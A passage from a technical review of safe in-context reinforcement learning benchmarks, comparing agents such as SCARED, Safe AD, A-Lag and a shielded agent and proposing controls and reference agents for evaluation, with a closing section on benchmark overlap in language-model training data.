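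With this many measures, almost any agent will rank first on at least one. The evaluator should choose one main safety measure before running the test, based on the kind of harm. The total cost suits small, repairable harms that add up. If an operator has to stop work after every violation, the violation rate is a better choice. If a single bad episode could injure someone, the mean of the worst 5 percent should be the main measure, and the test needs enough layouts for that 5 percent to include more than one or two.

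## Checking that improvement comes from the agent's history

A log of rewards and costs can show that an agent's return rose and its cost fell over a test run, but not why. In-context adaptation means, more specifically, that the agent improves because it uses the record of its earlier episodes. Moeini and colleagues argue that improvement in their setting must come from this record, because the task and the parameters stay fixed during a test run and only the context changes.

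If a frozen network started every episode in the same place, with the same targets and an empty context, its average performance would stay flat across episodes. A clear rise over many runs therefore proves that something carries over between episodes, but not that the context carries it or that the agent has learned where the hazards are.

### Other ways to get a rising curve

A *fixed search habit* may suit every map. An agent with a good habit and no memory is easy to spot, because it does well from the first episode and its curves are flat. It is much harder to spot if it also repeats whatever last earned a reward. Suppose such an agent has a 5 percent chance of finding the goal in each episode until it succeeds, and forgets every failed search. By episode 50 it has found the goal in $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92$ percent of runs. Its average return climbs smoothly from 0.05 to 0.92, and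 its cost falls too if the route it found crosses fewer hazards than a search does. This agent uses its history, but it has learned nothing from the hazards it hit on failed attempts.

An agent's habits can also depend on the length of its history, regardless of the content. An agent trained on histories in which later episodes have lower costs could learn to be more careful in later episodes. In the running tasks, this would look much like learning from the history. Kwon and colleagues found that the costs of Safe AD and A-Lag drop sharply after the first episode in HalfCheetah, and that the return falls too. Either a robot that has discovered the speed limit or one that always slows down after its first episode would produce these curves.

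An agent that recognizes a similar training task improves quickly and then plateaus, because it stops learning once it has settled on a match. Recognition is a plausible explanation for improvement in the running tasks, where every test limit is close to one used in training, but it is less plausible for the hazards on the large grid. Two unrelated maps with 50 hazards each on 168 squares would share only about 15 hazard locations if hazards were spread uniformly, so a recalled map would be wrong about most of them. An evaluator can test for recognition by taking a training map and moving one hazard onto the agent's usual route. An agent that learns from hitting the hazard will soon go around it if it can, while an agent that relies on the old map will keep hitting it.

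*Steering by the return target* can occur in agents that receive a return-to-go (RTG). If the evaluator raises the target from one episode to the next, the higher target alone may increase the return.

Finally, an *adjustment outside the context*, such as a parameter update or a correction rule that runs between episodes, can lower costs from the second episode onwards even if the network doesn't use its history.

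The table lists controls for these explanations and shows whether the three Safe ICRL papers report them. SCARED is the agent that Moeini and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on many tasks. The shielded agent adds a filter that makes risky actions less likely.

| Control | Question it answers | SCARED | Safe AD and A-Lag | Shielded agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the context between episodes | Does anything else carry over? | No | No | No |
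| Insert the history of another task | Does the content of the record matter? | No | No | No |
| Hide the costs in the record | Does the agent learn from harm? | No | No | No |
| Vary the context length | How far back does the agent need to look? | 150, 1,500 and 3,000 steps | 100, 500 and 1,000 steps, for an older Safe AD | 300 and 1,500 steps |
| Keep the RTG fixed during a run | Does the target cause the rise? | Has no RTG | Yes, in the later work | Has no RTG |
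| Switch off other adjustments | Does a correction cause the rise? | Has none | Yes, for A-Lag | Only by comparison with a separately trained SCARED |

### Editing the record

If an agent carries nothing over between episodes except its context, *clearing the context* should keep both curves at their first-episode level. The control is still worth running to check for leaks. If the curves keep improving, the evaluator may have forgotten to reset some internal memory, or a target may be changing between episodes.

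Moeini and colleagues compare SCARED with two methods that update their parameters during the test and keep no record across episodes. They attribute these methods' failure to the missing history. But the methods also differ from SCARED in their training and type of network, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the history. It's also unclear how the networks compare in size. Moeini and colleagues report 205,510 parameters for the two methods and call this comparable to SCARED, but elsewhere they put SCARED at about 6 million.

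A no-history condition should remove only the history. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes a no-history condition that also removed a filter the agent normally used. A follow-up experiment therefore tested all four combinations of history and filter. With the default prompts, removing the history changed the agents' behavior whether or not the filter was on, while removing only the filter changed little.

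*Inserting the history of another task* shows whether the agent uses what the record contains. The inserted history should have the same length, budget and number of successes as the agent's own. An agent that responds only to the amount of experience will do equally well with either history, while one that uses the content will walk to where the goal was on the other map. If hazards are spread uniformly, that walk is about as dangerous as one made with no record, because squares the wrong record marks as clean are about as dangerous as unknown ones. The evaluator should then let the run continue and count how many episodes the agent takes to stop relying on the false record.

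The control most relevant to safety is *hiding the costs*. The evaluator sets every cost in the record to zero and leaves the positions, actions and rewards unchanged. If return still rises but cost no longer falls, the agent had been learning from its costs. If neither curve changes, the agent was improving without learning about hazards, like the one that repeats its last success. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) similarly set rewards to zero throughout an agent's history, but did so to study the network's internal representations. Reward information sometimes appeared to push the representation of the rewarded state further from those of the other states.

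A safe agent's remaining budget can reveal the hidden costs. Safe AD and A-Lag receive the cost-to-go with every state in their record, so a drop from 5 to 4 reveals a hazard even if the cost entry is zero. The pseudocode for SCARED also stores the remaining budget with each step. The evaluator therefore has to hold these entries constant as well. If the evaluator edits only past episodes, the agent still sees its correct current budget.

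An edited record may also affect the agent simply because it has been edited. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) compared ways of shortening the history of language-model agents on 80 tasks. Random deletion at a setting of 5 percent raised the average reward from 0.627 to 0.680 but lowered the reward on coding tasks from 0.691 to 0.598. On the grid, an evaluator can control for such side effects with a second edited record that has the right number of costs but assigns them to the wrong squares. This record resembles the network's usual input, except that its information about the hazards is false.

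Changing the order of the record can separate an agent that knows the map from one that repeats a route. If its steps are shuffled individually, the record still shows where the hazards are but no longer shows a route. However, a network may do badly on a shuffled record only because it was never trained on one. *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that adapt to new partners, tried shuffling during training. Shuffling single steps lowered performance, but shuffling blocks of 20 consecutive steps did not. Shuffling whole episodes is a milder test that keeps every route intact and removes only the trend from early to late episodes.

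### How far back the agent can look

Moeini and colleagues varied the context length on the small grid. They trained SCARED with contexts of 150, 1,500 and 3,000 steps, and Safe AD with 100, 500 and 1,000. SCARED did better with long contexts and struggled with short ones, while Safe AD did better with short ones. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

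A context of 1,500 steps holds a whole test run on this grid, while one of 150 steps holds only five full-length episodes. SCARED's weaker results with 150 steps are therefore the best published evidence that it uses experience from many episodes ago. They are not conclusive, because the networks were trained separately and the one with the short context may have learned a worse way to search. A better test would take the network trained with 1,500 steps and remove the oldest episodes from its record during the test. If the evaluator removes only whole episodes, the shortened record resembles the early part of an ordinary run, which the network was trained on.

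Training and test runs on this grid never exceed 1,500 steps, so a 3,000-step context can't give SCARED any more information about the task than a 1,500-step context. Any difference between the two results must come from something else, such as chance variation in training, and gives a rough idea of how large a difference has to be to be meaningful.

It is harder to explain why Safe AD does better with short contexts. A context of 100 steps holds little more than three full-length episodes, yet Safe AD improved over 50 episodes on this grid. One reason may be that successful episodes are short. If a route to the goal takes eight steps, 100 steps hold twelve repetitions of it. Each repetition puts the route back in the context, so an agent that simply repeats its last success can keep reaching a goal it found 40 episodes ago. It does lose the information from older failed searches, including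 the hazards it hit.

The return-to-go (RTG) may also explain some of the improvement. Moeini and colleagues collected 50,000 steps of learning history for each cost limit on the grid, and a window of 100 consecutive steps is 0.2 percent of that. The network would see almost no improvement within such a window. They label the data with the RTG to distinguish early, intermediate and expert phases of training, so the network may have learned to infer how well it should act from the RTG rather than from its history.

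They suggest that Safe AD does worse with longer contexts because it is hard to learn from a fixed dataset how early actions affect much later results. They also used a smaller model for this comparison than for their main results, which may have made long contexts harder to use. Doing worse with longer contexts does not prove that an agent ignores its history, because old information can be misleading. The agents in *CooT* improved with up to five episodes of context and got worse with more.

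Kwon and colleagues do not report a context-length comparison for their newer agents, Safe AD and A-Lag. These agents have contexts of 100 steps on the large grid (about 3.3 full-length episodes), 500 in the arena (about 6.7) and 400 in the running tasks (about 2). A full-length test run is several times as long as the context, so by the end of the run, its start is no longer in their context.

*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) determines what a memory test measures by comparing the agent's context length with the number of steps between an event and when the agent needs to recall it. If every such gap fits into the context, the test measures only short-term memory, which is the use of information still in the context. If no gap fits, it measures only long-term memory. If only some gaps fit, the test can't measure long-term memory separately. On the small grid, every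 gap fits into SCARED's 1,500-step context, while possibly only some fit into Safe AD's 100-step context.

An evaluator can measure the effect of these gaps from existing logs, which record each time an agent comes next to a hazard it has hit before, how many steps have passed since the last hit, and whether the agent steps on it again. If repeated hits become much more common after 100 steps, the context limit is a likely cause. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a simpler version of this idea. The agent sees a signal on the first step and earns a reward only if its action on step N matches it, so the test becomes harder as N grows. One agent's training had carried information back over only 30 steps, which clearly explained its results.

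### Targets and corrections

The RTG is easy to control. Kwon and colleagues draw it once per test run and start every episode with the same value, so it can't explain improvement from one episode to the next. To measure how strongly the RTG affects the agent's behavior, an evaluator can run the same map with a low and a high RTG and compare the first episodes, when the agent has little or no history to use.

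A-Lag is a more difficult case because it adjusts itself outside the context. After each episode, it updates a multiplier λ, which starts at zero:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \Pi_{[0,\lambda_{\max}]}\left(\lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k) - \delta}{B_{\max}}\right).$$

Here η is a step size, $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget in the range, and Π keeps the result between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$. During the next episode, A-Lag multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{-\lambda \hat{c}}$, where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted immediate cost in scaled units, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. On the large grid, η and $\lambda_{\max}$ are both 1, and $B_{\max}$ is 15. If an agent with a budget of 5 has a cost of 11 in its first episode, λ rises to $6/15 = 0.4$. The probability of an action with a predicted cost of 1 then falls by about a third relative to that of an action with a predicted cost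 of 0. If the second episode has a cost of 2, λ falls to 0.2.

Kwon and colleagues call this "in-context dual adaptation", and the network's parameters stay fixed. But the multiplier λ keeps a small record of how far the agent has exceeded its cost budget, and a hand-written rule updates it outside the network. λ could therefore lower the cost of an agent whose network doesn't use its earlier episodes. The two kinds of adaptation also interact, because the network predicts the cost of each action from its context and λ only sets the weight of that prediction.

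A-Lag with its correction switched off (λ held at zero) has the same training objective for actions as Safe AD, so the two differ only through variation in training. This version therefore helps separate the effect of the correction from that variation. The difference in mean episode cost between A-Lag and Safe AD is the difference between A-Lag with and without the correction, plus the difference between the uncorrected version and Safe AD. Readers can calculate both from the published averages.

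| Environment | A-Lag minus Safe AD | Part from separate training | Part from the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large grid | −0.40 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| PointGoal | −0.35 | +0.16 | −0.51 |
| CarGoal | −2.97 | −0.49 | −2.48 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.11 | +0.19 | −0.30 |
| Ant | −1.47 | −2.01 | +0.54 |

The multiplier accounts for most of the reduction in CarGoal and about half of it on the large grid. In Ant, the network had a lower cost before the multiplier had any effect.

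Kwon and colleagues also tested a constant multiplier, which lowers the probability of costly actions but does not adapt during the run. On the large grid, a constant value of 0.3 gave a mean cost of 3.47, compared with 3.64 at zero and 3.45 with the adaptive multiplier. Most of the multiplier's effect on mean cost in this environment therefore does not require adaptation. In CarGoal, the adaptive multiplier did clearly better than the constant one, with 11.80 against 13.29, but its penalty was also larger on average in training tasks. They did not test a constant multiplier of matching size.

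These comparisons isolate the multiplier but don't show how much the context contributes. To measure this, an evaluator should plot the cost of each episode with λ set to zero, and also run a version with the multiplier active but the context cleared. If costs fall in the version without context, the multiplier alone is responsible.

The shield needs a similar control. It carries no memory of its own between episodes, because all its parts are frozen and read the same record as the agent. But Kwon and colleagues trained the shielded agent with additional objectives and compared it with a SCARED agent trained without them. Testing the trained shielded agent with its shield switched off would show how much of the difference comes from filtering actions.

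### Reference agents

Even if all these controls show that an agent learns from its history, a return of 0.5 could be excellent on a hard set of maps and poor on an easy one. A benchmark should therefore include four simple agents that face the same maps and budgets as the tested one:

- An agent that *stands still* shows what return and cost are available for doing nothing.
- A *random* agent shows how often the goal turns up by luck, and how much harm aimless movement causes.
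- A *hand-written searcher with memory* shows what an agent can achieve without seeing the map.
- An agent that *knows the map* shows the best possible result within the budget.

The random agent and the agent that knows the map define a scale for return:

$$\text{score} = \frac{G_{\text{agent}} - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{map}} - G_{\text{random}}}.$$

The next table applies it to invented results on the small grid.

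| Agent | Final return | Mean episode cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Random | 0.08 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Tested agent | 0.53 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| Searcher with memory | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| Knows the map | 0.98 | 0.1 | 1 |

The searcher scores 0.80 rather than 1 because it doesn't know the map. The gap between 0.50 and 0.80 is more useful to a developer, because the searcher's score shows that an agent with the same information can close it.

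The tested agent's cost of 1.2 is too high for its average return of 0.53, even though the searcher's cost is higher. The reference agents can be mixed by using the searcher in 66 percent of test runs, chosen at random, and standing still in the rest. This mixture has the same average return, but its mean cost is only about 0.99. The same calculation can show whether an agent that seems conservative makes good use of the risks it takes.

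The scale depends on the quality of the searcher. The rule-based teacher that Kwon and colleagues wrote is a good starting point. On the grid, it never repeats a move that incurred a cost. It tries a new move with probability $0.1 + 0.9\,B/B_{\max}$, where $B$ is the remaining budget, and otherwise usually waits. With 5 left out of a maximum of 15, the probability is 0.4. But waiting doesn't make an unknown square safer, and it uses up steps in an episode that has only 30. A searcher that keeps trying new moves until its budget runs out, and then stays on known squares, might find the goal sooner while still staying within the budget. Evaluators should use the best simple searcher they can write and confirm that it has no hidden access to the map. Kwon and colleagues checked this by rerunning their teacher on the logged observations alone, which reproduced every history on the grid.

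Improvement should be scored separately from the final return. An evaluator can subtract the agent's first-episode return from its final return, then divide by the same difference for the searcher. An agent with a fixed strategy that works on every map could have a high final return but an improvement score near zero.

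## What tested agents have scored

Three studies have tested agents on the Safe ICRL benchmarks. Each presents a new way to control costs: SCARED in the paper that introduced the benchmarks, a shield called Q-Barrier in May 2026, and A-Lag later in 2026. No study ran all three on the same tasks, so the scores are more useful for comparing agents within a study than for judging which is best overall.

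| Agent | Training before the test | What changes during the test |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | Reinforcement learning on many tasks, with a penalty for episodes over budget | Context |
| Safe AD | Imitation of learning histories that include costs | Context |
| Constrained decision transformer (CDT) | Imitation, with one target each for reward and cost | Context |
| MAML with a cost penalty | Search for starting parameters that a few updates can adapt | Parameters |
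| SafeMeta | As MAML, with an update rule meant to keep every step safe | Parameters |
| Q-Barrier | As SCARED, plus a model of future cost | Context, with a filter on actions |
| A-Lag | As Safe AD, plus a model of immediate cost | Context and a cost multiplier |

### One multiplier for all episodes

SCARED uses direct reinforcement learning over many tasks, as in RL², with a penalty for cost. The textbook method gives each constraint its own multiplier, which sets the penalty per unit of cost over the limit and rises for as long as the agent breaks the constraint. With a separate constraint on each of 50 episodes, this would take 50 multipliers. Moeini and colleagues rejected that design because it fixes the number of episodes in advance, and because multipliers for late episodes get fewer updates when some training runs are short, which makes training unstable.

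They use a single multiplier λ and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\Big] - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta\big]_+ .$$

Because of the bracket, only episodes over budget incur the penalty. Without it, cheap episodes would earn credit. On a budget of 5, an episode with a cost of 0 would cancel out one with a cost of 10. After each change to the policy, the method updates the multiplier according to the costliest episode:

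$$\lambda \leftarrow \Big[\lambda + \eta \max_k \big(\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta\big)\Big]_+ .$$

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while any episode is over budget and falls when all of them are under it.

If the multiplier λ is high enough, the agent gains nothing by exceeding its cost budget. For example, if each unit of cost over the budget can add at most 0.2 to the return, then for any λ above 0.2 the best policy stays within budget, where the penalty is zero and only the return matters. Moeini and colleagues prove that if the policy and multiplier updates reach a fixed point, where neither changes any more, the policy is optimal for the original constrained problem. At such a point, either λ is zero or the costliest episode uses exactly its budget on average. The theorem assumes that each policy update finds the best possible policy for the current λ, which neural network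 training cannot guarantee, and it does not show that training ever reaches a fixed point.

The published pseudocode draws a new budget for each training task and shows it to the agent, but checks whether an episode went over budget using a separate, fixed δ. An agent trained exactly this way would have no reason to react to the budget it sees. SCARED does react, so the actual program presumably uses the drawn budget for the check too.

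### The first comparison

Safe AD learns by imitating the learning histories of a safe algorithm. In the first study, that algorithm was PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that learns one task at a time and raises a cost multiplier when its costs exceed a limit. Moeini and colleagues ran it with limits of 0, 2.5 and 5 on the grid. In the arena and the running tasks, they used only a limit of 0 and ran it for 2 to 5 million steps.

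The high costs in those histories come mostly from early in training, before the algorithm had learned much. None of the histories shows a skilled agent using a large budget well. Giving Safe AD a large budget in these tasks may therefore lead it to imitate the algorithm's early, unskilled behavior.

The other two competitors change their parameters during the test. MAML (Finn et al., 2017) looks for starting parameters from which a few training steps are enough to learn a new task. The tested version also subtracts a weighted cost in its objective. SafeMeta (Xu and Zhu, 2025) calculates each safe update from a formula. Neither agent has access to a record of earlier episodes when it chooses an action.

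SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over the test run in all five environments, and it did better than every competitor. Safe AD also improved on both measures on the grid, but more slowly. In the arena its return rose but its cost did not fall, and in Ant its return fell and its cost rose. SafeMeta had fairly high returns in the running tasks but did not reduce its violations. MAML with a cost penalty did not adapt well in any environment.

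Moeini and colleagues published these returns and costs only as curves, which show SCARED ahead, but the size of its lead is hard to state. A lack of resources does not explain Safe AD's weaker results. On the grid, Safe AD used about 4 million environment steps, including those for collecting its data, and a network of about 25 million parameters, while SCARED used about 1 million steps and 6 million parameters. However, Safe AD saw far fewer different maps.

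Further tests on the grid also suggest that the training data affects performance. When trained on only 5 percent of its histories, Safe AD behaved randomly on the test maps. Moeini and colleagues also tried histories that were easier to produce, made by adding noise to the actions of a single optimal policy. An agent trained on these failed on the test maps too. Random noise produces wandering, and an agent that copies it does not learn how to search around hazards.

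### Checking the budget before each action

SCARED receives its remaining budget as an input, but nothing prevents it from choosing an action it can't afford. In their paper on shielding, Kwon and colleagues add an explicit check. Four trained networks, called critics, each estimate how much cost the agent will incur in the rest of the episode if it takes action $a$. The shield uses the highest of the four estimates, $\hat{Q}^+(a)$, because an underestimate is the more dangerous error. The margin is the remaining budget $B$ minus this estimate:

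$$b(a) = B - \hat{Q}^+(a).$$

On the grid, the shield multiplies the agent's probability for each action by $e^{-[-b(a)]_+}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. An action with a positive margin $b(a)$ keeps its weight before rescaling. Suppose 3 units of budget remain and the agent is equally likely to go left, with a predicted cost of 2, or right, with a predicted cost of 5. Going right would exceed the budget by 2, so the shield multiplies its probability by $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. After rescaling, the agent goes right 12 percent of the time.

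For the robots, which have infinitely many possible actions, the shield samples eight candidates from the agent's own policy and chooses among them, with the same penalty for actions predicted to exceed the limit. It can't choose a safer action outside those eight.

Kwon and colleagues tested a version that is more lenient than the formula. Before the comparison, it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 on the grid and in the running tasks, and by 1.5 in the arena. Without a further rescaling of costs in the program, the agent in the example would then go right 22 percent of the time. Kwon and colleagues mention these factors only in the notes to their pseudocode, but a 50 percent allowance matters to anyone who wants to use the shield as a safety check.

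Kwon and colleagues also prove that, after any action, the best margin available at the next step is at least that action's margin minus two error terms, one for the critics and one for the model that predicts the next state. This bound doesn't guarantee safety, because the shield sometimes picks actions with a negative margin and the errors can add up over an episode. During the tests, they checked a closely related condition on the critics, which held at about 90 percent of steps in the arena and in Ant, but only 72 percent on the grid and 71 percent in HalfCheetah.

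### What the shield changed

The test used 100 tasks per environment and 100 different budgets. Kwon and colleagues trained SCARED and the shielded agent with the same basic procedure for the same length of time, then compared them over the whole range of budgets.

| Environment | Change in total return, Q-Barrier against SCARED | Change in mean episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54.4% | −44.1% |
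| Point | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |
| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |

The shielded agent had a higher return in four of the five environments, at equal or lower cost. The gains were clearest on the grid and in Ant. On the grid, its mean return per episode was 0.90, versus 0.62 for SCARED, and its mean cost was 0.87 versus 1.66. In Ant, its return was 324 versus 248, and its cost was 0.34 versus 1.34.

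The result in the arena is less favorable to the shield than the table suggests. The shielded Point robot incurred more cost than SCARED until episode 3, and the Car robot until episode 2. From then on, their costs were 25 and 20 percent lower, and Kwon and colleagues emphasize these later episodes. Over whole runs, however, the higher cost at the start offsets almost all of this reduction. A robot goes through those first episodes each time a user puts it into a new building.

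Surprisingly, the shielded agent started with higher costs, even though it has a filter against costly actions. The filter is probably not the main reason. Kwon and colleagues trained the shielded agent with additional objectives, which may have made the underlying policy explore more aggressively. That would also explain why it found goals sooner.

In HalfCheetah, the shield reduced the mean cost from 1.84 to 0.35 and the return from 253 to 154. By the benchmark's objective, this looks more like a loss than the more conservative compromise Kwon and colleagues call it. The budgets ranged from 0 to 5 and averaged 2.5, so SCARED was already within budget on average without the shield, and an agent gets no credit for unused budget. The likely cause is the shield's prediction model, whose error in HalfCheetah was at least five times as large as in any other environment.

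Kwon and colleagues also tested the shield with 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidate actions. The number hardly mattered in the arena, but larger sets raised both return and cost in the running tasks. A stricter version of the shield, which removes over-budget actions whenever a within-budget one is available, had higher return and cost than the standard version in HalfCheetah and performed much like it elsewhere. The 39 percent loss therefore applies to one setting of the shield, which its designers chose not to tune for each environment.

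On the grid, the difference was largest at small budgets. With a budget near 1, the shielded agent's total return over 50 episodes was above 40, while SCARED's was below 10. Kwon and colleagues count the shielded agent as within budget here, but they apply the limit to the average cost over the run. An agent that hits 12 hazards in the first three episodes and none afterwards has a mean cost of 0.24. If hazards were spread uniformly, a search limited to one hazard per episode would take about 13 episodes on average and leave a total return of around 38. The real layouts differ, so this estimate is rough, but a return above 40 suggests that the agent sometimes exceeded the budget in early episodes and offset this with lower costs later.

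### A teacher that knows about budgets

Safe AD could have failed in the first study because it imitated the histories badly or because the histories themselves were poor. In their work on algorithm distillation, Kwon and colleagues replaced PPO-Lagrangian with the rule-based teacher that searches a task without seeing its goal, hazards or speed limit. The teacher searches until it receives its first reward in the goal tasks, or its first cost in the running tasks, and then exploits what it has found as far as the remaining budget allows.

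In the running tasks, the teacher therefore breaks the speed limit on purpose. It runs at the slowest speed that has incurred a cost so far if the cost budget allows, and otherwise at the fastest speed that has not, so even an agent that copied it perfectly would incur costs. But in Ant, Safe AD's mean cost per episode was 5.55 on the test tasks, well above the teacher's mean of about 2.8 on the training tasks. Safe AD seems not to have fully copied the teacher's control over its costs.

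Half of the training histories come from a strong version of the teacher, and the rest come from a weaker version that earns about half as much once it has found the task. Kwon and colleagues included both so that the student would learn from good and mediocre behavior. On the large grid, the main agents trained on about 9,900 histories from 309 tasks, nearly 15 million steps in total. The older Safe AD had trained on 8 tasks.

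A-Lag starts from the same kind of network as Safe AD and adds the multiplier that rises after an episode over budget and makes costly actions less likely in the next one. Unlike the shield, it considers only the immediate cost of each action, so it can't detect that a harmless move leads into a dead end full of hazards. Kwon and colleagues prove that, with the history held fixed, raising λ never raises the expected predicted cost:

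$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat{c}] = -\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat{c}) \le 0,$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted immediate cost and $\pi_\lambda$ the adjusted policy. The equation also shows when the multiplier is useless: if every action has the same predicted cost, the variance is zero and nothing changes. Nor does it cover the actual cost of an episode, since different actions lead to different places. In Ant, switching the multiplier on raised the mean cost.

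### Lower costs at a price

The next table lists the final return and mean episode cost of the three imitation methods. In PointGoal and CarGoal, the return is the share of successful episodes.

| Environment | Safe AD: return | Safe AD: cost | A-Lag: return | A-Lag: cost | CDT: return | CDT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large grid | 0.894 | 3.85 | 0.832 | 3.45 | 0.010 | 2.14 |
| PointGoal | 0.173 | 10.04 | 0.164 | 9.69 | 0.326 | 16.98 |
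| CarGoal | 0.489 | 14.77 | 0.461 | 11.80 | 0.468 | 20.97 |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 | 3.70 | 218.5 | 3.59 | 284.9 | 22.06 |
| Ant | 350.9 | 5.55 | 286.4 | 4.08 | 387.0 | 43.24 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower final return in four. The cost differences on the large grid, in CarGoal and in Ant are larger than chance variation between test tasks would explain. Those in PointGoal and HalfCheetah are not, so the two agents' costs there are about equal. A-Lag's best trade-off was in CarGoal, where its return was 6 percent lower and its cost 20 percent lower. Its worst was in Ant, where its return was 18 percent lower (286.4 against 350.9) and its cost 26 percent lower.

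The PointGoal comparison is not very informative, because every method succeeded in fewer than 35 percent of the final episodes, and Safe AD and A-Lag each failed in about five out of six.

CDT had the highest return in both running tasks because it largely ignored the speed limit. Its mean cost in Ant was 43, while the largest budget tested was 15. On the large grid, it hardly ever found the goal. That failure may not be due to the original method, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. The original receives its reward and cost targets at every step, whereas the version Kwon and colleagues tested receives them only once, at the start of its context. Kwon and colleagues also trained their version with the settings they used for Safe AD and did not tune it separately.

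On the large grid, the choice of training budgets had a larger effect than A-Lag's multiplier. Training on varied budgets instead of only the maximum improved Safe AD's final return by 0.167 and A-Lag's by 0.123, and lowered each agent's mean cost by about 0.8. Kwon and colleagues suggest that varied budgets prepare an agent for more situations. They divided all combinations of remaining reward and remaining budget into 400 cells. Training histories with varied budgets reached all 400 cells, while those with only the maximum budget reached 179.

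This explanation does not fit the other environments as well. In PointGoal and CarGoal, varied budgets nearly doubled the success rate but also raised Safe AD's costs. The varied histories covered the possible combinations more evenly in every environment, but both agents improved on both return and cost only on the large grid and in HalfCheetah.

### Ranking a method together with its data

With PPO-Lagrangian histories, Safe AD's return in HalfCheetah and Ant was below zero in every episode. With the teacher's histories, its return reached 206.7 in HalfCheetah and 350.9 in Ant, and its success rate in the Car task rose from about 5 percent to 49 percent. The later results show that the first study was not enough evidence to conclude that imitation doesn't work in these environments.

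The teacher may not account for all of the improvement, because the later study also changed other things. It gave the running tasks a wider range of speed limits and longer episodes, and it gave the agent many more training tasks, new training settings and different reward targets. Kwon and colleagues state that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the histories.

A second experiment in the same paper does isolate the effect of the strong teacher's data. Kwon and colleagues trained each method on 16 histories per task and varied only the share that came from that teacher, keeping the test tasks and networks the same.

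| Final return | Safe AD | A-Lag | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weak teacher only | 166.4 | 168.6 | 240.0 |
| HalfCheetah, strong teacher only | 462.5 | 386.1 | 349.9 |
| Ant, weak teacher only | 188.7 | 204.6 | 89.0 |
| Ant, strong teacher only | 419.2 | 391.4 | 516.2 |

CDT ranks first with the weak teacher and last with the strong one in HalfCheetah, and the reverse in Ant. Better histories raised Safe AD's return in HalfCheetah by 296, while Safe AD and A-Lag differed by 12 in the main comparison.

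The ranking by cost also varies. Across five environments and five mixtures of histories, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in 16 of 25 cases. But in Ant with only the weak teacher, A-Lag's cost was 18.95 and Safe AD's was 6.15. A stronger teacher does not always help. In PointGoal, Safe AD's success rate was 20.5 percent with the weak teacher and 14.2 percent with the strong one.

A score on these benchmarks therefore reflects both the method and its training data. A benchmark could address this by running two competitions. In one, the organizers would supply a fixed set of histories, so that differences in score come from the method. In the other, developers could generate any data from the training tasks and would report how many tasks and steps they used. SCARED and other agents that learn by interacting with the environment would fit only the second.

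### Scores from different papers

Similar mean returns can reflect different performance if episodes differ in length. SCARED's mean return in HalfCheetah was 252.75 in the shielding study, and Safe AD's mean return over all episodes in the later study was 242.5. Both sets of speed limits run from 0.5 to 2 times the default. Episodes in the later study last 200 steps, while the shielding study collected 1,500 steps per training run, which fits 20 episodes of 75 steps. If the shielding study's test episodes were also 75 steps long, SCARED earned about 3.4 per step and Safe AD about 1.2.

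The two studies' results in the arena also can't be compared directly. The shielded Car robot's return exceeded 0.9 by its fifth episode, while the best agent in the later study's main comparison had a final return of 0.489 with the same robot. The later study generated its layouts with a milder version of the placement rule, which should have made the test easier, if anything. The gap might mean that learning by interaction works much better than imitation in the arena, but the studies also differ in their training tasks and test layouts.

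Kwon and colleagues left SCARED and Q-Barrier out of the later study because both learn by interacting with the training environments, while Safe AD and A-Lag learn from fixed histories. That is a fair reason if the aim is to study imitation, but a developer choosing an agent still doesn't know whether Safe AD with good histories can match SCARED.

Moeini, Kwon, Feng and Zhang, all at the University of Virginia, co-wrote all three papers. The two later papers therefore are not independent replications, though they show that the benchmarks can be reused. In every study, the people who proposed the new method also helped design the benchmark and trained the competing agents, and choices such as the simplified CDT can unintentionally affect a ranking. The group has openly reported unfavorable results, including the shield's loss of return in HalfCheetah and the nine cases in which A-Lag did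 not have the lower cost.

Moeini and colleagues have released their code and benchmarks, and the shield's code is also public. An outside team could therefore retrain SCARED and Q-Barrier from new random seeds, train Safe AD and A-Lag on the teacher's histories, and test all four on the same version of the tasks.

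## Testing language-model agents whose training data is unknown

Anyone who retrains SCARED or Safe AD can list the maps the agent trained on. Outsiders have no such list for a large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, so the center-to-edge split has no equivalent. An evaluator can still move the goals and hazards on a grid toward the edge, but nobody outside the company that trained the model knows how many similar grids were in its training data.

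Overlap between a benchmark and a model's training data is sometimes discovered by accident. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose earlier versions present colored grids as arrays of numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These match the benchmark's colors, but the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor the benchmark. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that ARC-AGI data was well represented in the model.

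The paper also describes how a developer could beat hidden puzzles without seeing them. A model generates similar puzzles and solves them, a checker confirms the solutions, and the developer trains on the results, repeating this up to millions of times. The hidden puzzles then fall between puzzles used in training, so the model can solve them by interpolating, with little or no adaptation during the test.

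### Substitutes for a known split

Evaluators have several ways to make familiarity less likely, and each rules out something different.

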